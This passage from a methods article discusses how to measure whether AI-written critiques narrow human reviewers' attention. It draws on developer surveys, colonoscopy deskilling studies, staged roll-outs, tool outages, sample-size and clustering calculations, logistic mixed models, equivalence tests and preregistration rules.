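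Narrowing can cause raters to miss more defects when the critic flags fewer of them. If narrowing lowers a rater's detection rate for unflagged defects by 10 percentage points, a critic that flags 72 of 100 defects leaves 28 for the rater, who misses 2.8 more of them than without the critique. A critic that flags 4 leaves 96, and the rater misses 9.6 more. If the critique doesn't narrow attention, the extra loss is zero in both cases. Coverage therefore helps estimate how much harm narrowing could do, but not whether raters search less. The narrowing effect may also depend on coverage, because people who see a critic miss nearly everything will probably stop trusting it.

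The 109 cases show that some people still found problems the AI had left out. Nobody knows how many they would have found without the AI's comments, or whether they read those comments first. Comparing changes with and without an AI review would not settle this. Among changes where reviewers commented on the instruction file, 79% of those with both a human and an AI reviewer received a substantive comment, compared with 59% of those with only human reviewers. But the 79% includes comments from the AI, and projects may request more reviews for changes that look risky.

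Developers report omissions and say they worry about relying on AI. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Each figure below is a share of the people who answered the relevant question.

| Developers' answer | Share |
|---|---|
| AI comments missed important issues at least half the time | 54% |
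| Worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI | 46% |
| Used AI comments to understand a change or guide their attention | 57% |
| Thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews | 78% |
| Thought AI had made their reviews worse | 4% |

The third answer describes a plausible route to narrowing, since a reviewer who focuses on the comments has less attention for other lines. But it could also describe someone who uses the comments to decide which other parts of a change to examine more closely. The widespread belief that reviews have improved doesn't count against narrowing, because reviewers can see the defects that AI helped them find but not the ones it led them to overlook.

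The worry about insufficient reviews may have more than one cause. Developers also reported larger changes and more pressure to review quickly since their colleagues began writing code with AI. 47% said they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, while 19% said they did so less often. Newman and colleagues found strategies that developers considered helpful for every main difficulty with AI review except over-reliance. This is a good reason to run an experiment at such a company, but the survey can't provide the missing recall figures.

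### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Software that marks possible growths on live video has given doctors similar help during colonoscopies for several years. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined whether doctors used to this software did worse without it. The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

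No software marked anything during these colonoscopies, so this isn't a narrowing effect. It may be evidence of carry-over, which would make an experiment underestimate narrowing if it withholds critiques from long-time users.

The comparison shows that the detection rate was lower in the second period, but not why. All four centres introduced the software within three weeks, between 25 November and 14 December 2021, so anything else that changed that winter would have affected the second period at every centre. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, lists time trends, different patients and seasonal variation as other possible explanations.

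Patients in the second period had a median age of 59 instead of 62, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower once AI was introduced. But adjustment can correct only for recorded differences, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients.

The detection rate also doesn't measure recall, because nobody knows how many patients had an adenoma that the doctor missed. Suppose doctors consistently find an adenoma in 71% of the patients who have one. If the share of patients with an adenoma falls from 40% to 31.5%, the detection rate falls from 28.4% to 22.4%, even though doctors search just as well. A company that counts the defects in its raters' reports before and after introducing a critic has the same problem, because the model the raters evaluate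 may have improved in the meantime.

A later Norwegian trial did not find the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

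| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI than before it. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower (95% confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher), without adjustment for differences between patients. A drop as large as the Polish estimate therefore seems unlikely among these doctors, but a smaller one is possible.

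Both studies may be right. In Poland, doctors alternated between days with and without AI, so they may have stayed in the habit of relying on it. In Norway, doctors worked without the software for the entire last phase and may have readjusted. The Norwegian trial is also a before-and-after comparison that ran from 2021 to 2025, so practice or a change in the kinds of patients could have hidden a decline. Neither study had a group of similar doctors who never used AI over the same period.

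### Staged roll-outs and tool outages

A staged roll-out can supply the missing comparison group. An organisation that plans to give a critic to eight teams can introduce it to two teams every three months, in random order. The teams still waiting then show how recall changes for reasons other than the critic. Suppose recall on unflagged defects falls from 50% to 42% in the first teams to get the critic, and from 52% to 49% over the same months in the teams still waiting. Three of the eight points probably reflect something that affected all the teams, which leaves a drop of about 5 points as the narrowing effect. This estimate assumes that recall would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both sets of teams, and with so few teams, chance differences can be large.

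As with random withholding, the organisation has to run the critic on every document from the beginning and have independent readers list the defects in a sample from each period. The Polish centres could not have used this method even with a complete list of growths, because they all started using AI at nearly the same time, leaving almost no period when only some of them had it.

Outages offer an easier comparison. If the critic fails for an afternoon, raters work without it for a reason usually unrelated to the documents. The organisation can run the critic on those documents the next day, identify the defects it would not have flagged, and compare raters' recall on them with recall on unflagged defects in similar documents from the days before and after. Since different documents contain different defects, the organisation would need many outages, or a second set of raters who judge the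 same documents with the critique.

Some outages are not random. A critic may fail because unusually many documents arrived at once, and raters will then miss more defects because they are rushing. Raters may also put difficult documents aside until the tool works again, which would make unaided recall look better than it is. The organisation can check for both problems by comparing the number, length and type of documents that raters completed during the outage with those from an ordinary afternoon. Withholding critiques at random avoids these problems, but logs of past outages may already exist.

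An outage shows how people who are used to a critic work without it, and a staged roll-out provides a baseline from people who have never had one. The difference between the two groups' recall on unflagged defects estimates carry-over, but the estimate will be too low if raters search harder than usual when they know the critic has failed.

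## How many raters, documents and defects a study needs

Several of the studies described so far collected many judgments from only a few people, so counting judgments makes them look more precise than they are. In the experiment by Matsumoto and colleagues, for example, the three radiologists had 72 chances to find an unmarked lesion, but one of them accounted for the entire fall in recall.

### Why judgments are not independent

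A judgment here means one rater's chance to report one defect. The simplest formulas for error bars assume that judgments are independent, but judgments that share a rater, a document or a defect are correlated. A thorough rater finds more defects than average in every document, all raters miss more defects in a confusing document, and most raters miss a subtle defect.

Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ. For raters, it is 0 if two judgments by the same rater are no more alike than judgments by different raters, and 1 if all of a rater's judgments are identical. If each rater makes m judgments and either always or never sees critiques, the study needs more judgments by a factor called the design effect:

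design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most intraclass correlations (ρ) are between 0 and 0.20. Even a low correlation matters when each rater makes many judgments. With ρ = 0.02 and 100 judgments per rater, the study needs about three times as many judgments as it would if they were all independent.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, showed that ignoring how questions are grouped can understate the standard error in tests of language models. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error was 0.44 points when all questions were treated as independent and 1.34 points after accounting for shared passages. The test was about as informative as one with a ninth as many independent questions.

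The same problem affects human ratings. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated comparisons between two models by resampling real ratings. In one dataset, 123 people had each rated the same 350 conversations. With 5,000 resampled ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 when the simulation ignored who gave each rating and 0.045 when it accounted for this. In another dataset, the same people had rated every comment in a batch of 20. Accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed for a significant result from 500 to 2,500.

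An analyst can get more accurate error bars by resampling whole raters, keeping each rater's judgments together. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, does this with groups of related questions. Clustered standard errors, the method behind Miller's larger figure, are another option, but they are too small when there are few groups. *GYROval* (2026) gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum and notes that with 11 to 20, a test meant to have a 5% false positive rate has a rate of 8–12%. Most of the critique experiments described here had fewer than 50 raters.

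### How many raters

Suppose unaided raters find 50% of the unflagged defects, and an experimenter wants to detect a fall to 40%. The usual targets are 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. If p₁ and p₂ are the two recall rates, the number of independent judgments needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

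The first bracket comes from the targets of 5% significance and 80% power. With rates of 50% and 40% in the two groups, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or about 385 judgments per group. If each rater makes 10 judgments and the correlation between judgments by the same rater (ρ) is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so each group needs about 730 judgments from 73 raters.

| Judgments per rater | Raters per group, ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 |
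|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 385 | 385 | 385 |
| 10 | 56 | 73 | 108 |
| 50 | 27 | 45 | 83 |

Giving each rater five times as much work reduces the number of raters needed by much less than a factor of five. With ρ = 0.1, each group needs at least 39 raters, no matter how many judgments each rater makes.

Only unflagged defects count towards these totals. If a document has five defects and the critique flags three, a rater has to review five documents to provide 10 judgments. The two groups together would complete about 730 reviews, which would take about 600 hours at the average speeds that Tufano and colleagues measured for short programs.

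A study needs far fewer raters if it randomises critiques within each rater. If every rater makes five judgments with a critique and five without, differences in thoroughness between raters cancel out, and about 70 raters are enough in total, instead of 146. This assumes no carry-over and that critiques affect all raters equally. The second assumption looks doubtful given the results of Matsumoto and colleagues. If the effect varies between raters with a standard deviation of 15 points, the study needs about 87 raters.

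### How many different defects

None of these calculations allows for differences between defects. If an experimenter showed 146 raters the same ten defects, the results would be precise for those ten but might not hold for defects in general.

Suppose the true narrowing effect averages −10 points over all defects of the relevant kind, but varies from defect to defect with a standard deviation of 15 points. The table shows the best a study could do with unlimited raters.

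| Distinct unflagged defects | Smallest possible margin of error (95%) | Highest possible power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±13 points | 32% |
| 10 | ±9 points | 56% |
| 20 | ±7 points | 85% |
| 40 | ±5 points | 99% |

The figures for five and ten defects are optimistic because they assume the experimenter already knows how much the effect varies. Nobody has measured that variation for critiques, so the 15 points are only an illustration. But simulations based on real experiments show the same kind of limit. *Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power in the on-line study* (2024), which examines experiments on how people produce words, reports a case in which 20 items gave less than 60% power even with 96 participants.

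More raters can make a false conclusion more likely. Suppose the effect averages zero over all defects but varies by the same 15 points. The average over ten chosen defects will usually be somewhat above or below zero by chance. An analysis that treats those ten as the only defects of interest will find a significant effect about 24% of the time with 385 independent judgments per group, and about 65% of the time with ten times as many. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) notes that this error rate can approach 100% as participants are added.

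Pandita and colleagues recommend more raters per item, whereas the word-production study found that adding items often helps more. They measured different things, and the best choice depends on whether raters or items vary more. For attention narrowing, a pilot with perhaps 20 raters and 20 defects would give a first idea of which varies more. Until someone runs one, it seems wise to use at least 40 unflagged defects and to spread them over many documents, since defects in the same document are likely to resemble each other.

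### A significant result that disappeared

Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, shows how much this can matter. The study tested AI code reviewers, not people, but its structure is common in experiments with planted defects. Kwon planted defects in eight program files and ran several review procedures three times on each file. One procedure, which took a second look at the code, found the planted defect in 22 of 24 runs, while a single-pass procedure found it in 14. A standard test that treats the runs as independent gives p = 0.017, which most journals would accept as significant.

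The three runs on a file were far from independent. In 21 of the 32 sets of three runs (four procedures on eight files), the procedure found the defect either every time or never. Kwon therefore repeated the test with the file as the unit of analysis. The second look did better on five files, worse on none and equally well on three. If the two procedures were equally good, the probability that all five differences would favor the same procedure is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625, so the result is no longer significant.

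The p-value of 0.0625 may overstate the evidence for a difference. One of the five files had no clean copy to compare with the damaged one, so Kwon had to infer the answer from the reviewers' reports. Without that file, the same calculation gives 0.125. Most of the gap between the two procedures also existed before the second pass. They started with identical prompts, yet on the first pass one found the defect in 20 runs and the other in 14.

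Kwon changed the analysis after seeing the data, so reports both p-values. Eight files could reveal only a very large benefit, so the result doesn't show that a second look is useless. Kwon calculates that a new study would need 12 files if the second look helps on 60% of them and harms none, and 25 if it helps on 30%. More runs on the same eight files would barely help. Giving eight documents to hundreds of raters has much the same problem.

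### The regression model

A regression can allow for raters, documents and defects at the same time. The usual choice is a logistic model, which predicts the log-odds that a rater reports a defect. If the probability is p, the log-odds are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 2.2. The model is

log-odds of a report = b₀ + b₁ × critique + b₂ × flagged + b₃ × critique × flagged + rater + document + defect

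Here "critique" is 1 if the rater saw the critique and 0 otherwise. "Flagged" is 1 if the critique written for that document points out the defect, even if this rater never saw it. The coefficients then have these meanings:

- b₁ is the change in log-odds on unflagged defects when raters see the critique. This is the narrowing effect on the log-odds scale.
- b₂ is how much easier the flagged defects are for unaided raters.
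- b₃, the interaction, is how much more the critique changes the log-odds on flagged defects than on unflagged ones.

The interaction can't serve as the test for narrowing because, like the difference between the two changes in recall, it also reflects the critique's help with flagged defects. In the table, unaided recall is 50% on every defect.

| | With narrowing | Without narrowing |
|---|---|---|
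| Recall on flagged defects with the critique | 90% | 95.5% |
| Recall on unflagged defects with the critique | 30% | 50% |
| b₁ | −0.85 | 0 |
| b₃ | 3.04 | 3.04 |

The interaction is the same in both columns, although only the first critique harmed the search for other defects.

The meaning of b₁ depends on coding "flagged" as 0 and 1. Some researchers instead code the two kinds of defect as −0.5 and +0.5, which makes b₁ the critique's average effect across the two kinds. In the first column that average is +0.67, which an analyst could easily misread as evidence of no narrowing.

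The analyst should also convert log-odds back into recall, because the same coefficient implies different losses at different baselines. A b₁ of −0.85 lowers recall from 50% to 30%, but only from 10% to 4.5%. To do the conversion, the analyst should predict recall on each unflagged defect with and without the critique, and average the differences. The scale can also change which kind of defect appears worse affected. If recall falls from 50% to 40% on moderately subtle defects and from 10% to 5% on very subtle ones, narrowing is worse for the moderately subtle defects in percentage points but worse for the very subtle ones in log-odds. Percentage points are the better scale for counting missed defects.

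The last three terms in the model are random effects, which treat the raters, documents and defects in the study as samples from larger populations. As written, they account only for differences in how much each rater finds and how hard each document or defect is. The model should also let the critique's effect vary between raters, documents and defects, through terms called random slopes. Leaving these out repeats the mistake described earlier and makes the error bars too narrow. *In dialogue with an avatar*, an experiment on how people adapt their grammar to a conversation partner, used random slopes for both participants and items.

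Small studies may not have enough data to estimate all these terms. A simpler analysis, close to what Miller recommends for comparing two models, is to calculate recall on each unflagged defect with and without the critique, subtract, and average the differences. The spread of the differences gives the error bar. If several defects come from one document, the analyst should first average their differences and use the document as the unit of analysis.

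### Claiming that there is no narrowing

A non-significant result doesn't show that attention stayed broad. Spadini and colleagues found no significant loss on the different bug, but their data were compatible with a fall of about 30 points. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends deciding in advance which effects would be too small to matter and testing whether the data rule out anything larger.

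The full procedure tests for effects that are too large in either direction. A developer who only wants to know whether a critique lowers recall on unflagged defects too much needs just one of the two tests, because an improvement is not a problem. Suppose the developer will tolerate a fall of up to 5 points. If the estimated effect is −1 point with a standard error of 2, the one-sided 95% limit is −1 − 1.645 × 2, or −4.3 points, so the developer can claim that any fall is smaller than 5 points. If the standard error were 3.5 instead, the limit would be −6.8 points and the developer could not claim this.

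Ruling out a 5-point fall in recall takes a larger study than detecting a 10-point fall. If the true effect is zero and unaided recall is 50%, a study needs about 1,240 independent judgments per group to rule out a 5-point fall with 80% power. With the same design effect of 1.9, that is about 235 raters per group instead of 73.

The limit should be based on the harm it would allow. If raters face 1,000 unflagged defects a month, a 5-point fall in the detection rate lets 50 more through. *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited*, a study of brain stimulation, set its limit at the effect size that an earlier experiment had a 33% chance of detecting. That method is useful for judging whether the earlier experiment was large enough to support its conclusion, but it is unrelated to how many missed defects a developer can accept.

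A study can also pass the test for bad reasons, such as using defects so subtle or so obvious that recall on them can barely fall. An average fall of 3 points could come from one rater in ten losing 30 points, so the developer should also look at the variation between raters.

### Rules to fix before the results are in

Matching reports to defects requires judgment. In the earlier free-delivery example, "customers who spend exactly £50 still pay" clearly counts as a match, while "check the delivery code" is too vague. "The delivery threshold looks wrong" could go either way. The experimenter should write down a rule for such cases.

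Medical trials give a rough estimate of the bias that could arise if the person who applies the rule knows which raters had a critique. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports that when assessors of subjective yes-or-no outcomes knew who had received the treatment, odds ratios were 0.64 times those in blinded trials (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), which made treatments look better. If recall were 50% in both groups, a bias of that size would make it appear to be 39% in the group with critiques. Matching a bug report is less subjective than many medical assessments, so the bias may be smaller. Its direction would probably depend on whether the assessor hoped to find narrowing.

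Testing the matching also helps. Kwon took 12 true claims about the code, altered each to make it false, and mixed them with 12 unaltered ones. The AI model that judged the claims rejected all the false ones and accepted 11 of the true ones. Kwon had discarded a first version of this test because the labels revealed which claims were false. Labels can also reveal a rater's group, for instance if the file names contain "assisted".

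The experimenter should count false reports as well as hits. If both drop, raters may be searching less or reporting more strictly. But if recall on unflagged defects falls from 50% to 40% while false reports stay at two per document, stricter reporting is a less likely explanation. Blinded adjudicators should check any report that matches nothing on the list of known defects before the experimenter counts it as false. The experimenter should separately count false reports that assisted raters copied from the critique.

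The rule for deciding which defects the critique flagged is the easiest one to adjust to fit the results. Suppose there are 40 unflagged defects, and vague comments hint at 10 of them. Assisted and unaided raters each find half of the 40, including 5 of the 10. If the experimenter sees the assisted raters' reports and decides that the 5 they found must have been flagged after all, 35 unflagged defects remain, of which assisted raters found 15, or 43%. Unaided recall is still about 50%, creating a false narrowing effect of −7 points. To prevent this, someone should classify every defect using only the critique and the list of defects, and register the classification before any rater starts.

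A registered rule also has to be exact. Kwon had predicted what it would mean if two procedures performed "similarly", but had not defined the word. When one procedure found the defect in 22 of 24 runs and the other in 18 of 24, Kwon had to choose a definition after seeing the result. The rule also has to be registered before scoring begins. Kwon registered the final version of one scoring rule four minutes after scoring had begun, and so does not claim to have fixed it in advance.

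The registration should also name one main comparison. A study of narrowing could compare near defects with distant ones, severe with minor ones, and early documents with late ones, and one of these comparisons will sometimes be significant by chance. Kwon made four comparisons between procedures. Correcting for those four alone raised the p-value from 0.017 to 0.068, even with all 24 runs treated as independent.
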